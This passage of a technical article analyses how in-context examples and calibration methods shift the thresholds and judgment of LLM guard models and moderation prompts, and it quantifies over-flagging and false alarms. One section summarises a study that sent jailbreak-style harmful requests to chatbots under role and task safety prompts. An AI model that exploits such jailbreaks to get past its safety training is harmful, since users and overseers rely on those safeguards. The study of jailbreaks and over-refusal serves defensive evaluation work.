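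The refusal threshold (c) averaged 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusal, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. Models also refused more readily when prompts were more explicit and included a fallback rule for doubtful cases than when prompts were vague (c fell from 0.51 to 0.36), while sensitivity (d′) barely changed (2.36 and 2.41). The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in d′.

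Those percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. c differed by up to 0.25 between kinds of prompt, and d′ differed by 0.21, from 2.46 with prompts that favoured answering to 2.25 with prompts that demanded evidence. Since d′ is a noisier measure, an effect of the same size explains a smaller share of its variation. The stronger argument for the study's conclusion is that d′ changed in different directions in different models.

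Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety judgment, because a model that recognised a dangerous request and offered a harmless alternative counted as not refusing. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received no more than 30 requests, though the main result also held for the ten open models that received all 850.

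A single sentence about how common a label is can shift a model's scores. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal judge's log-odds would differ by 2.77 between the two prompts. Base models changed theirs by less, but most models trained further as assistants changed theirs by more. If assistants treat the mix of labels in a few examples as a similar hint, they may overreact to that too.

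### Where discrimination itself fell

The clearest case of weakened judgment comes from medicine. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to predict whether cancer patients would die within 90 days, based on their hospital discharge summaries. Some prompts also included the summaries and outcomes of five other patients, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the patient being assessed. The test covered 5,666 records, and 16% of the patients died.

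| Prompt | AUROC | Accuracy | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| Five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |
| No examples, adjusted cut-off | 0.858 | 86.5% | 9% |

Examples raised accuracy by almost eight points but made the model worse at ranking patients by risk. The drop in AUROC, which measures that ranking, corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 1.5 to between 1.2 and 1.3. Without examples the model predicted death far too often, and the examples corrected that. Changing the cut-off raised accuracy further without harming the ranking. Predicting survival for every patient would have been 83.6% accurate.

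Zhan and colleagues then examined what the model's answer depended on. When the examples were similar patients, the model's log-odds depended on its own assessment of the new patient (weight 0.55) and the number of deaths among the five examples (weight 0.43). When the examples were random patients, the number of deaths still had a weight of 0.17, although it carried no information about the new patient. Because each patient came with different examples, this number varied between prompts and disturbed the ranking.

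A fixed set of examples can't cause harm in this way, because every item comes with the same labels, so their count can only add the same constant to each item. The similar examples on Bluesky couldn't either, because the number per label never changed. A guardrail that retrieves the most similar past cases regardless of label is more vulnerable to this.

Prompt length is another possible cause, since five summaries lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 to 16,000 tokens and the study had no control with neutral text. A better method of finding similar patients recovered about half of the loss, and a 32-billion-parameter model lost less, but no version with examples beat the summary alone. The model's internal state still held useful information, since a simple classifier trained on it reached an AUROC of 0.845 with similar patients in the prompt, compared with 0.795 for the model's own answers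 on the same data. Reading the model in a different way might therefore recover some of the loss, which a new cut-off can't do.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports larger drops for models that judge whether a text is AI-generated. Examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC from 0.73–0.75 to 0.50–0.60, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.85 to 0.72 on one dataset. Moving the threshold can't lower AUROC, so the models seem to have become worse at telling AI-generated text from human text, unless the examples changed the answer format in a way that made the scores unreliable.

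In moderation, the best candidate for weakened judgment is a test on toxic comments in software code reviews. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) found that examples lowered GPT-4.1's precision on toxic comments to 0.40, while recall, at 0.20, was no better than without examples. A stricter threshold should raise precision as it lowers recall, so a drop in precision with no gain in recall points to weaker discrimination. Together with the model's accuracy of 78%, these figures imply that about a fifth of the comments were toxic, so the model would have scored slightly higher by flagging nothing. But a model that catches so few toxic comments flags few comments overall, so a handful of changed verdicts could account for much of the drop in precision.

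Instructions can also weaken discrimination. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri merely told the two Qwen models that someone would have to repair the solution after the check, all 13 significant changes in d′ were decreases. False labels weaken discrimination too, since a uniform bias can't explain why GPT-J became less accurate when its examples were falsely labeled.

### Drops that could be either

We can't tell whether the largest failure on Bluesky came from a moved threshold or weaker judgment, because the paper doesn't say how many harmful posts Llama 4 caught when it was given similar examples. With the full policy, it caught 83% of the harmful random posts and flagged about 5% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of 2.6. With similar examples, it flagged about 48% of the harmless posts. If only its threshold had moved, it should have caught more than 99% of the harmful posts, which probably means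 all 24. If it caught 22, its d′ had dropped to about 1.4.

Several other studies report only one overall score for each prompt. The Reddit comparison gives accuracy, and the multilingual hate speech test with Llama 2 7B gives F1, as do the tests in which Gemma 2 and Llama 3 70B sometimes did worse with examples. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), examples improved toxicity detection for only one of four models, GPT-4o, and only when the prompt included at least three. The reported comparison doesn't separate misses from false alarms. In most of these cases, the hit rate and false-alarm rate with and without examples would have been enough to tell whether the threshold moved or the judgment got worse.

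## Correcting label bias by calibration

A developer with enough labelled posts can correct a shift in the threshold by trying different cut-offs. Calibration methods try to correct the shift without labels, by measuring the model's bias on some reference input and subtracting that bias from every score.

"Calibration" has two meanings. Zhao and colleagues compare their method to zeroing a weighing scale, which removes an offset from every reading. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A method can achieve either kind of calibration without the other.

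### An empty input as the zero point

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses an input with no content:

1. Keep the whole prompt, including the examples, but put "N/A" where the item would go.
2. Record the probability of each label word, scaled so that they add up to one. (The researchers averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word.)
3. For each real item, divide each label's probability by the one from step 2 and pick the label with the highest result.

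score(y) = P(y | item, prompt) / P(y | "N/A", prompt)

Suppose the model leans towards "UNSAFE" even when there is nothing to judge:

| | UNSAFE | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Item | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Item divided by empty input | 0.89 | 1.27 |

In log-odds, the item scores +0.49 and the empty input +0.85. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.36, which changes the verdict from UNSAFE to SAFE. The correction is the same as raising the cut-off for "UNSAFE" from 0.50 to 0.70. Like the PMI score, it subtracts the same constant from every item's score, so it can't change how the model ranks the items.

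Calibration often raised GPT-3's accuracy considerably. With one example, the small version's accuracy on DBPedia rose from 25.9% to 61.6%. Without examples, the full-size model's accuracy on AGNews rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. No GPT-3 result fell by more than 2.4 points. The size of the gain depended on the empty input, though. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

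Zhao and colleagues also report that calibration removed the drop from zero examples to one in three cases out of four. Their figures for the small GPT-3 support this only if the starting point is the *uncalibrated* prompt without examples. When both prompts are calibrated, one example still lowers accuracy on three of the four classification datasets where it did harm:

| Dataset | Uncalibrated: 0 → 1 example | Calibrated: 0 → 1 example |
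|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 44.7% → 33.0% | 63.2% → 59.6% |
| TREC | 31.0% → 24.3% | 38.8% → 36.8% |
| CB | 44.6% → 33.8% | 50.0% → 33.0% |
| DBPedia | 36.0% → 25.9% | 38.7% → 61.6% |

The drop shrank on AGNews and TREC, grew on CB and became a large gain on DBPedia. A developer who has calibrated a prompt that contains examples should therefore compare it with a calibrated prompt that has none.

### Random words from the task's own texts

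An empty input can't reveal a bias that comes from the vocabulary of the items. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* divides label bias into three types:

- *vanilla-label bias*, a preference for certain label words whatever the prompt, which includes common-token bias;
- *context-label bias*, which comes from the examples, their order and the prompt's format;
- *domain-label bias*, which comes from the kind of text the model has to judge.

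The third type is a particular problem in moderation. Given random English words in place of a tweet, GPT-J favored neither "neutral" nor "hate". When the random words were drawn from a set of tweets about hate speech, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the words came from tweets in both classes and formed no sentence.

Domain-context calibration uses such jumbled text as its reference. It draws as many random words from the unlabelled items as an average item contains, puts them in the item's place and records the label probabilities. It repeats this 20 times, averages the results and divides by them:

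score(y) = P(y | item, prompt) / average of P(y | random words, prompt)

The researchers tested it with eight examples per prompt. These are some of the F1 scores, averaged over the classes:

| Dataset | Model | Uncalibrated | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | GPT-J | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 |
| Hateful tweets | GPT-3 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| Offensive tweets | GPT-J | 59.4 | 51.0 | 68.3 |
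| Offensive tweets | GPT-3 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| White supremacist forum | GPT-J | 51.5 | 41.6 | 57.3 |
| White supremacist forum | GPT-3 | 49.9 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Hate speech about race (ETHOS) | GPT-J | 36.4 | 44.8 | 51.4 |
| Hate speech about race (ETHOS) | GPT-3 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 47.0 |

Contextual calibration lowered the score in four of these eight cases, while domain-context calibration raised it in all eight.

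The same paper has some of the best evidence on whether calibration repairs the harm that examples do. On three sets of tweets (hateful, offensive and ironic), adding eight examples lowered GPT-J's average F1 from 56.0 to 50.8 and GPT-3's from 51.5 to 47.4. With domain-context calibration, both with and without the examples, adding them changed GPT-J's score from 65.9 to 64.2 and GPT-3's from 61.4 to 61.8. Calibration removed most of the harm, which suggests that the examples had mainly moved the threshold. But GPT-J still did slightly better without examples, and both models are obsolete.

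### The average over a batch

Artificial inputs can also mislead the model, especially when it has to compare two texts. If the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the model tends to answer yes because they match. Zhou and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, from 81.2% to 56.9% on one such task. A guard model that judges a request together with the reply also compares two texts, so it might have the same problem.

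Batch calibration, their alternative, uses the real items as the reference. It averages each label's score over a batch of unlabelled items and subtracts the average:

corrected score(y) = log P(y | item, prompt) − average of log P(y | item, prompt) over the batch

About ten items were enough for good results. A live system can update a running average with each new batch, and the method needs no extra calls to the model.

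With one example per class, calibration raised average accuracy across 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. Without examples, it raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy only from 63.0% to 64.1%, so the prompts with examples evidently had more bias to remove.

Before calibration, examples lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on six of the 13 tasks:

| Task | Uncalibrated: without → with examples | Batch-calibrated: without → with examples |
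|---|---|---|
| CB | 85.7% → 45.7% | 67.9% → 78.2% |
| WiC (same word meaning?) | 58.3% → 50.7% | 58.3% → 61.1% |
| MRPC | 69.1% → 66.4% | 65.0% → 70.1% |
| BoolQ | 86.5% → 84.0% | 84.0% → 87.8% |
| SST-2 | 94.6% → 93.6% | 95.2% → 95.4% |
| ANLI-R3 (does a statement follow?) | 42.7% → 42.5% | 48.5% → 55.8% |

After calibration, the prompt with examples did better than the one without on all six. These results fit the view that examples can give a model both useful information and a harmful bias. The comparison is rough because the scores without examples come from a single run, while the scores with examples are averaged over five sets of examples.

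Without examples, batch calibration lowered accuracy on CB by 18 points. The test has only 56 items, so this amounts to ten additional errors, but the drop is still a reason for caution because CB has unequal numbers of items per class, which should cause trouble for this method.

### When most posts are harmless

Batch calibration treats any preference for one label in the average score as bias. If 97.5% of posts are harmless, an accurate model should give "UNSAFE" a low average probability, and the method then corrects an average that was already right.

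Suppose the average probability of "UNSAFE" over a batch is 0.05. Zhou and colleagues describe their correction as equivalent to dividing each label's probability by its average. The code would then flag a post with probability *p* if

*p* / 0.05 > (1 − *p*) / 0.95

which is true whenever *p* is above 0.05. A post that the model considers 94% likely to be safe would count as a violation. The exact formula averages logarithms instead of probabilities, which makes the cut-off the average log-odds of the batch. When most posts have low scores, this cut-off is usually even lower than 0.05.

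The bell-curve model behind d′ gives an idea of the damage. Suppose the log-odds of harmless and harmful posts form two equally wide bell curves, with a d′ of 2. The average of the whole batch then lies close to the middle of whichever group is larger:

| Share of harmful posts | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 96% | 42% |
| 2.5% | 97% | 48% |

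On a stream of 1,000 posts with 25 harmful ones, the corrected classifier would catch 24 of them and raise about 468 false alarms. The method discards the original cut-off, so it doesn't matter how good that cut-off was. Real scores may be less symmetrical, which would change the exact figures but not the direction of the effect.

Zhou and colleagues note in their discussion of limitations that the method needs a batch of inputs and that labelled data can reduce errors in the estimate, but they don't mention unequal classes. Correcting each batch separately would add another problem in moderation. A wave of abuse would raise the batch average and therefore the cut-off, just when the platform needs to catch more abuse.

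The other two methods similarly assume that an unbiased model would be undecided about the reference input. This is reasonable for film reviews, but a blank comment breaks no rule, so a good moderator should call it safe. Random words from an ordinary social media feed are also mostly harmless. A developer who knows the prevalence could add its log-odds to the corrected log-odds, which at 2.5% means subtracting about 3.7. None of the three papers tests this in moderation.

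Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, propose a method that doesn't depend on the mix of labels in the stream. Leave-one-out calibration uses the prompt's own examples:

1. Remove one example from the prompt and let the model judge its text with the remaining examples in view.
2. Repeat this for every example.
3. Average the label probabilities over the harmful examples and, separately, over the harmless ones.
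4. Take the mean of these two averages and divide by it, as in contextual calibration.

The last step weights each class equally, however many examples it has. The cut-off therefore lies roughly halfway between typical harmful and typical harmless scores. In the bell-curve model, this gives a false-alarm rate of 16% at any prevalence, which is much lower than 48% but would still cause 156 false alarms per 1,000 posts.

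On 279 classification tasks, leave-one-out calibration did better than the contextual and domain-context methods when the prompt had 8 or 16 examples. Contextual calibration helped little or not at all overall, and it increased label bias in models trained to follow instructions. Domain-context calibration mostly failed to help these models when the prompt had 8 or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspect that such models rarely see placeholders or jumbled words in training. If they are right, the large gains on GPT-3 and GPT-J don't reliably predict how well the same methods would work on a current assistant model.

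The study also varied the mix of labels among eight examples on 197 two-label tasks. The mix had little effect on bias or performance until more than three quarters of the examples had the same label. If the model groups the harm labels together, the 90 harmful and 10 safe examples on Bluesky would be past that point.

### Tests on guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied contextual and batch calibration to nine guard models. The models used their usual instructions, so the study doesn't show whether calibration corrects the harm caused by in-context examples. It is still the most direct test of these methods on safety judgments.

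The researchers judged each method by expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted a model's verdicts into 15 groups by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is right on 70% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence, the gap for that group is 25 percentage points. This is calibration in the second sense, and it can improve without the model getting more verdicts right.

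Temperature scaling, the third method in the comparison, shows this clearly. It divides the raw score of every label by the same positive number T, which with two labels means

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

A T above 1 makes the model less confident. With T = 2, an item with a 62% probability of "UNSAFE" drops to 56%, and one with 98% drops to 87.5%. But dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign, so a probability above 50% stays above 50%. Temperature scaling therefore can't change a two-way verdict at the usual 50% cut-off, and it can't remove a bias towards one label. It can still help a system that sends low-confidence verdicts to a human.

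Contextual calibration lowered the average error on users' requests for five of the six guard models that can classify them, and it did better than temperature scaling for four. On chatbot replies, temperature scaling lowered the error of eight of nine models, while contextual calibration raised it for seven. Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration suits requests and temperature scaling suits replies.

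The result for requests is weaker than it looks, because two of the seven test sets contain only harmful requests. On such a set, any push towards "unsafe" makes the model look better. Leaving those two sets out gives the averages in the last column:

| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank request | Error on all seven sets: before → after contextual calibration | Error on the five mixed sets: before → after |
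|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5 → 25.8 | 19.7 → 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9 → 20.0 | 20.7 → 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1 → 15.4 | 19.2 → 19.9 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 22.7 → 21.7 | 19.7 → 15.2 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 22.0 → 21.8 | 15.5 → 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4 → 24.1 | 18.1 → 33.7 |

On the mixed sets, contextual calibration helped only two of the six models. The method can fail because it treats a model's prediction on a blank request as bias, even when the prediction is correct. WildGuard, for example, classifies a blank request as safe with 99.5% confidence, so the method lowers its cut-off for "unsafe" to about 0.5%. This reduced WildGuard's error from 6.3 to 0.1 on one of the all-harmful sets, but raised it from 33.8 to 58.7 on a mixed set from OpenAI. The method helped most with the defensive version of Aegis Guard,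 the only model that rated a blank request more likely unsafe than safe.

Batch calibration did badly where the classes were most uneven. It raised the error of all six models on both SimpleSafetyTests, where every request is harmful, and ToxicChat, where about 13% are. WildGuard's error rose from 4.4 to 25.2 on SimpleSafetyTests, and the permissive Aegis Guard's rose from 8.2 to 27.9 on ToxicChat. Liu and colleagues suspect that the mix of labels in the test sets distorted the estimated bias. They don't report false-alarm rates after calibration, so it is still only a prediction that calibration causes many false alarms when harmful requests are rare, though the ToxicChat results lend it some support.

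### One-sided predictions that calibration leaves in place

In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tested whether calibration stops a model from giving nearly everything the same label, using a task outside safety. They had two open models, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral Small 22B, decide whether short extracts from computer system logs showed a fault. Half of the extracts in each of the four sets of logs were faulty. The prompts had no examples, two fixed examples, or the three most similar past extracts with their labels.

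The researchers counted a combination of model, dataset and prompt as one-sided if it labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts as faulty:

| Prompt | Uncalibrated | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

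Neither method changed the total much, and contextual calibration made two balanced combinations one-sided. Batch calibration's failure is surprising because the method should work best when half of the extracts are faulty, as they were here. A few extreme scores may have pulled the average away from the rest, leaving most items still on one side of it. The count also doesn't measure accuracy, since a classifier that guesses at random would be balanced too.

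In *TriCalRAG*, similar examples worked better than either correction. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is because the examples give the model information about the particular extract, whereas calibration applies the same correction to every extract. That is plausible for logs, where the same fault tends to produce nearly the same lines. On Bluesky, however, similar examples made over-flagging worse.

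Batch calibration worked much better in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), which tested models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It corrected one-sided predictions in almost every case, while contextual calibration failed. The best method therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so a developer can't choose one from published averages.

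A correction also applies only to the prompt that produced it. If a guardrail retrieves new examples for every post, the bias changes each time, and contextual calibration needs extra calls to the model for each post. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this impractical for systems that must answer quickly or cheaply. Batch calibration avoids the extra calls, but it then averages over many different prompts, so it can't remove the bias of any one of them.

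A developer who changes the examples or upgrades the model also needs to measure the bias again, because an old correction usually doesn't transfer well. *RBCorr* (2026) tested corrections under conditions different from those in which they were learned, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Corrections met that standard in 22% of transfers between datasets and 10% of transfers between models or between prompts.

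### Hidden probabilities and labelled data

All these methods need the probabilities of the label words, so, as Liu and colleagues note, they don't work with commercial models that don't provide them. A developer could estimate these probabilities by asking such a model for the same verdict many times and counting the answers, but 20 repetitions cost 20 times as much and still leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points for a borderline post.

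These formulas probably do little for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time the model reaches the label word, so the probability of that word is probably close to 0 or 1. Subtracting 0.85 from log-odds of 8, for example, does not change the verdict. If the examples biased the verdict, they did so during the reasoning, and none of these formulas corrects that. This is an inference, because the papers that introduced the three main methods predate reasoning models, but it applies to many of the models that a developer would use today.

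Where scores are available, the obvious alternative is to choose the cut-off using labelled posts. On AGNews, contextual calibration came close to the best correction Zhao and colleagues could find using labels. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of batch calibration that multiplies the batch average by an adjustable strength, which they chose using 128 labelled items per class. With two classes, adjusting the strength only moves the cut-off, so this amounts to choosing the cut-off on labelled data. Accuracy changed by 2 points or less on seven of the eight two-class tasks and rose by almost 6 on the eighth, MRPC, so labels added little on most of these academic test sets.

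Labels should add much more on a real stream of posts, because without them the developer can't tell whether a low average score reflects bias or a lack of harmful posts. A random sample of 1,000 posts would include about 975 harmless ones, enough to set a cut-off that flags 2% of harmless posts, give or take about one percentage point. But it would include only about 25 harmful posts, so an estimated recall of 80% could be off by 16 percentage points in either direction.

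## Choosing and testing examples for a guardrail prompt

Calibration is meant to repair a prompt that already contains examples. A developer can also consider whether to include examples at all, and the companies that make the models offer advice on this.

Anthropic's older guide, *Multishot prompting*, recommended three to five examples and stated "More examples = better performance". Its current guide for Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, doesn't include that statement in its advice on examples. Anthropic still calls examples a reliable way to steer an answer's format, tone and structure, and expects a few good ones to improve accuracy. It recommends examples that resemble the real use case, cover edge cases, and vary enough that the model doesn't pick up "unintended patterns".

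OpenAI is more reserved about examples. In a help article, it tells developers to start without them, add some if the prompt fails, and fine-tune a model if that doesn't work either. In advice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI also recommends trying reasoning models without examples first, because they often don't need them.

OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for applying written policies, makes examples a standard part of the prompt. According to *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an unofficial tutorial that summarises the guide, a policy prompt should have instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples. The examples should be borderline cases, some labelled 1 for a violation and others 0 for safe content. The tutorial recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can handle about 10,000.

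### Where the advice fits the evidence

Starting without examples fits the evidence well, since models that already did well without them usually gained little from them. Including borderline cases with both labels is also sensible, because the best prompts on HateCheck paired the nearest hateful sentences with the nearest harmless ones. The warning about unintended patterns matches the medical experiment, where the labels were balanced overall but not within each skin tone.

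The examples in the published templates are ordered less carefully. *Building a moderation filter with Claude* (Albert, 2024), an Anthropic recipe, moderates a forum for roller-coaster fans with four examples labelled BLOCK, BLOCK, ALLOW, ALLOW. The template in *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), from LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, also puts two violations before two harmless examples. A model with recency bias would lean towards "allow" with either prompt. Reversing the order isn't generally safer, because Lu and colleagues found that the best label pattern differed between models.

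The advice to choose "relevant" examples is also ambiguous. A developer might take it to mean retrieving the most similar past cases, which caused the most false alarms on Bluesky. Or they might copy the mix of labels in the real stream, which would make nearly every example harmless.

The recommended policy length may not suit other models. Bluesky's full policy is several times longer, but it gave every model a higher F1 than short label descriptions did. A developer should measure the effect before cutting a detailed policy to make room for examples.

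Albert recommends including examples for ambiguous cases. One of the four examples is a complaint about a local park that ends with the wish that the place would burn down, and it is labeled BLOCK. The forum's rules ban explicit violence but allow park reviews and some crude language. A model could learn from this example either to block threats of arson or to block angry reviews. Albert tried the prompt on only one new post and didn't compare it with the same prompt without examples.

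Written rules can cause the same problem. Anthropic's separate guide, *Content moderation*, uses prompts with no labelled examples. The first prompt lists categories such as "Specialized Advice", and a later one adds a definition of each. With the definitions, Claude flags a comment that it is a great time to invest in gold, which it had allowed under the first prompt. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, but the comment is on the guide's own list of allowed content, so by that list the definition created a false alarm. A new rule therefore needs the same testing as a new example.

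### Llama Guard's early result

In 2023, Meta published one of the first measurements of how examples in the prompt affect a guard model. Meta had trained the model, Llama Guard, on its own harm categories, and used 1,680 texts labelled by OpenAI to test whether a prompt could adapt it to OpenAI's categories. The few-shot prompt had two to four examples per category, and the safe examples were harmless texts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones (hard negatives).

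They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the proportion of harmful items in the test.

| Prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, no examples | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
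| OpenAI's own moderation system, for comparison | 0.856 |

If the paper's table is right, part of the last gain of 0.025 may come from the category descriptions rather than the examples. The table lists descriptions only for the prompt with examples, but the paper's text suggests that the prompt without examples had them too.

AUPRC depends only on how the model ranks the texts, so the result suggests that the added material helped it rank unsafe texts above safe ones. AUPRC doesn't measure false alarms at the usual cut-off, so these could have risen even as the ranking improved. Still, *Llama Guard* is evidence that well-chosen examples can help a model apply a policy it was not trained on.

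### Examples in protective system prompts

The effect of examples may also depend on how the instructions are worded. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two system prompts meant to keep a chatbot's replies safe. One gave the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant that refuses harmful requests. The other gave it the task of providing safe answers and refusing requests that could cause harm.

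The researchers added three examples to each prompt. These were either ordinary questions with answers, such as the capital of France, or harmful requests with refusals. They then sent harmful requests designed to get around the models' safety training, and a guard model judged whether each reply was safe. This table shows how many percentage points the examples added to the share of safe replies on the main test:

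| Model | Role prompt: ordinary questions | Role prompt: refusals | Task prompt: ordinary questions | Task prompt: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average of all five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
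| Average without the reasoning model | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. The average gains they report for role prompts, 2.0 and 2.2 points, exclude the reasoning model, but their averages for task prompts include it. The 2.0 figure also seems to exclude Llama 2, the other model that got worse. Across all four of the study's test sets, scores fell on average for both kinds of prompt, by 0.6 and 0.9 points for role prompts and by 3.0 and 4.0 points for task prompts.

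Wang and colleagues suggest that examples of a well-behaved assistant reinforce the role, but compete with the instruction in a task prompt for the model's attention. They didn't measure attention, and they call this a hypothesis. They also argue that the role keeps its influence because it comes at the start of the prompt, but in their set-up the task instruction comes there too. The results also don't fit their claim that the harm to task prompts comes mainly from length. They describe the refusals as the longer examples, but refusals left Llama 2's score unchanged, while ordinary questions lowered it by almost ten points.

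The study measured the models' own replies, not a classifier's verdicts, so it can't show whether a moderation prompt should begin with "You are a moderator" or "Your task is to classify". It also used only one wording of each prompt, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. For guardrails, the study is useful as a warning that the same examples can help under one instruction and do harm under another.

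### A test before adding examples

A developer therefore has to test examples in the exact prompt and model they plan to use. The test set could have 5,000 harmless messages and 500 harmful ones, all labeled by human reviewers. The harmless ones should come from a random sample of real traffic. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 randomly sampled messages to find 500 harmful ones, so most of the harmful ones will have to come from user reports and past decisions. Those are probably more blatant than the messages a system misses, so the measured miss rate will probably be too low.

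None of the test messages, nor any near copies of them, should be in the pool from which the developer draws examples. The test could then run as follows:

1. Run the prompt with the full written policy and no examples. Run it twice, because some verdicts may change by chance alone.
2. Add four harmful and four harmless examples. Make five random draws and put each in four different orders, which gives 20 prompts.
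3. Change the balance of the labels. Replace two examples in each draw to make five prompts with six harmful and two harmless examples, and five with the reverse.
4. Exchange the label words in the prompt without examples and in five of the balanced ones. If 1 means a violation and 0 means safe, swap them in the instructions and the examples alike. If the labels are words, try a different pair.
5. For every prompt, record the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the number of unreadable answers.

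This makes 38 runs and 209,000 verdicts. At the prices in Anthropic's moderation guide and about 1,000 tokens per prompt, the input would cost about $21 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and about $1,045 with Claude Opus 5. Output, including any reasoning, would cost extra.

The 20 balanced prompts show how much the results depend on which examples are drawn and how they are ordered. If some prompts beat the baseline and others do worse, the best one may have done well by chance, so the developer should choose a prompt on one half of the test set and measure its performance on the other. The skewed prompts show whether the mix of labels affects the model's judgments. If the model flags more with six harmful examples than with two, consistently across draws, part of the effect comes from the label mix and not from what the examples teach about the policy.

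The label words need testing because they differ between templates, even for a single model. For gpt-oss-safeguard, LM Studio uses 1 and 0, while a guardrail library from Mozilla.ai uses "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". According to the library's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, an answer without a readable verdict fails the check, so the developer needs to count unreadable answers separately from real verdicts.

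The library returns no score either, so a developer who finds too many false alarms can't raise the cut-off. A partial solution, from Anthropic's moderation guide, is to ask for a risk level from 0 to 3. The developer can then flag anything at or above level 1, 2 or 3, and compare prompts at similar false-alarm rates.

### One million messages a day

The error rates from the test set still have to be applied to the real stream. If π is the share of harmful messages, then

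precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a service receives one million messages a day and 0.5% of them are harmful. That is 5,000 harmful messages and 995,000 harmless ones. Without examples, the guardrail catches 80% of the harmful messages and flags 2% of the harmless ones. With examples, the false-alarm rate rises to 5%. The table shows the result for three possible levels of recall:

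| Prompt | Recall | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80% | 4,000 | 19,900 | 16.7% |
| Examples | 80% | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7.4% |
| Examples | 90% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8.3% |
| Examples | 100% | 5,000 | 49,750 | 9.1% |

The examples cause 29,850 more false alarms a day. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, that adds about 249 hours of work a day. Even if the examples helped the guardrail catch every harmful message, more than nine in ten flags would be false.

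In the case with 90% recall, accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages would rise from 89% to 92.5%, and the examples would look like a clear success. On the real stream, each additional harmful message caught comes with about 60 more false alarms. The examples also haven't improved discrimination, since d′ is 2.9 with and without them. If the system outputs a score, the developer could get almost the same result by leaving out the examples and lowering the cut-off, which would catch about 89% of harmful messages at a 5% false-alarm rate.

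That might still be a good trade if people review the flagged messages, but probably not if the service deletes them automatically.

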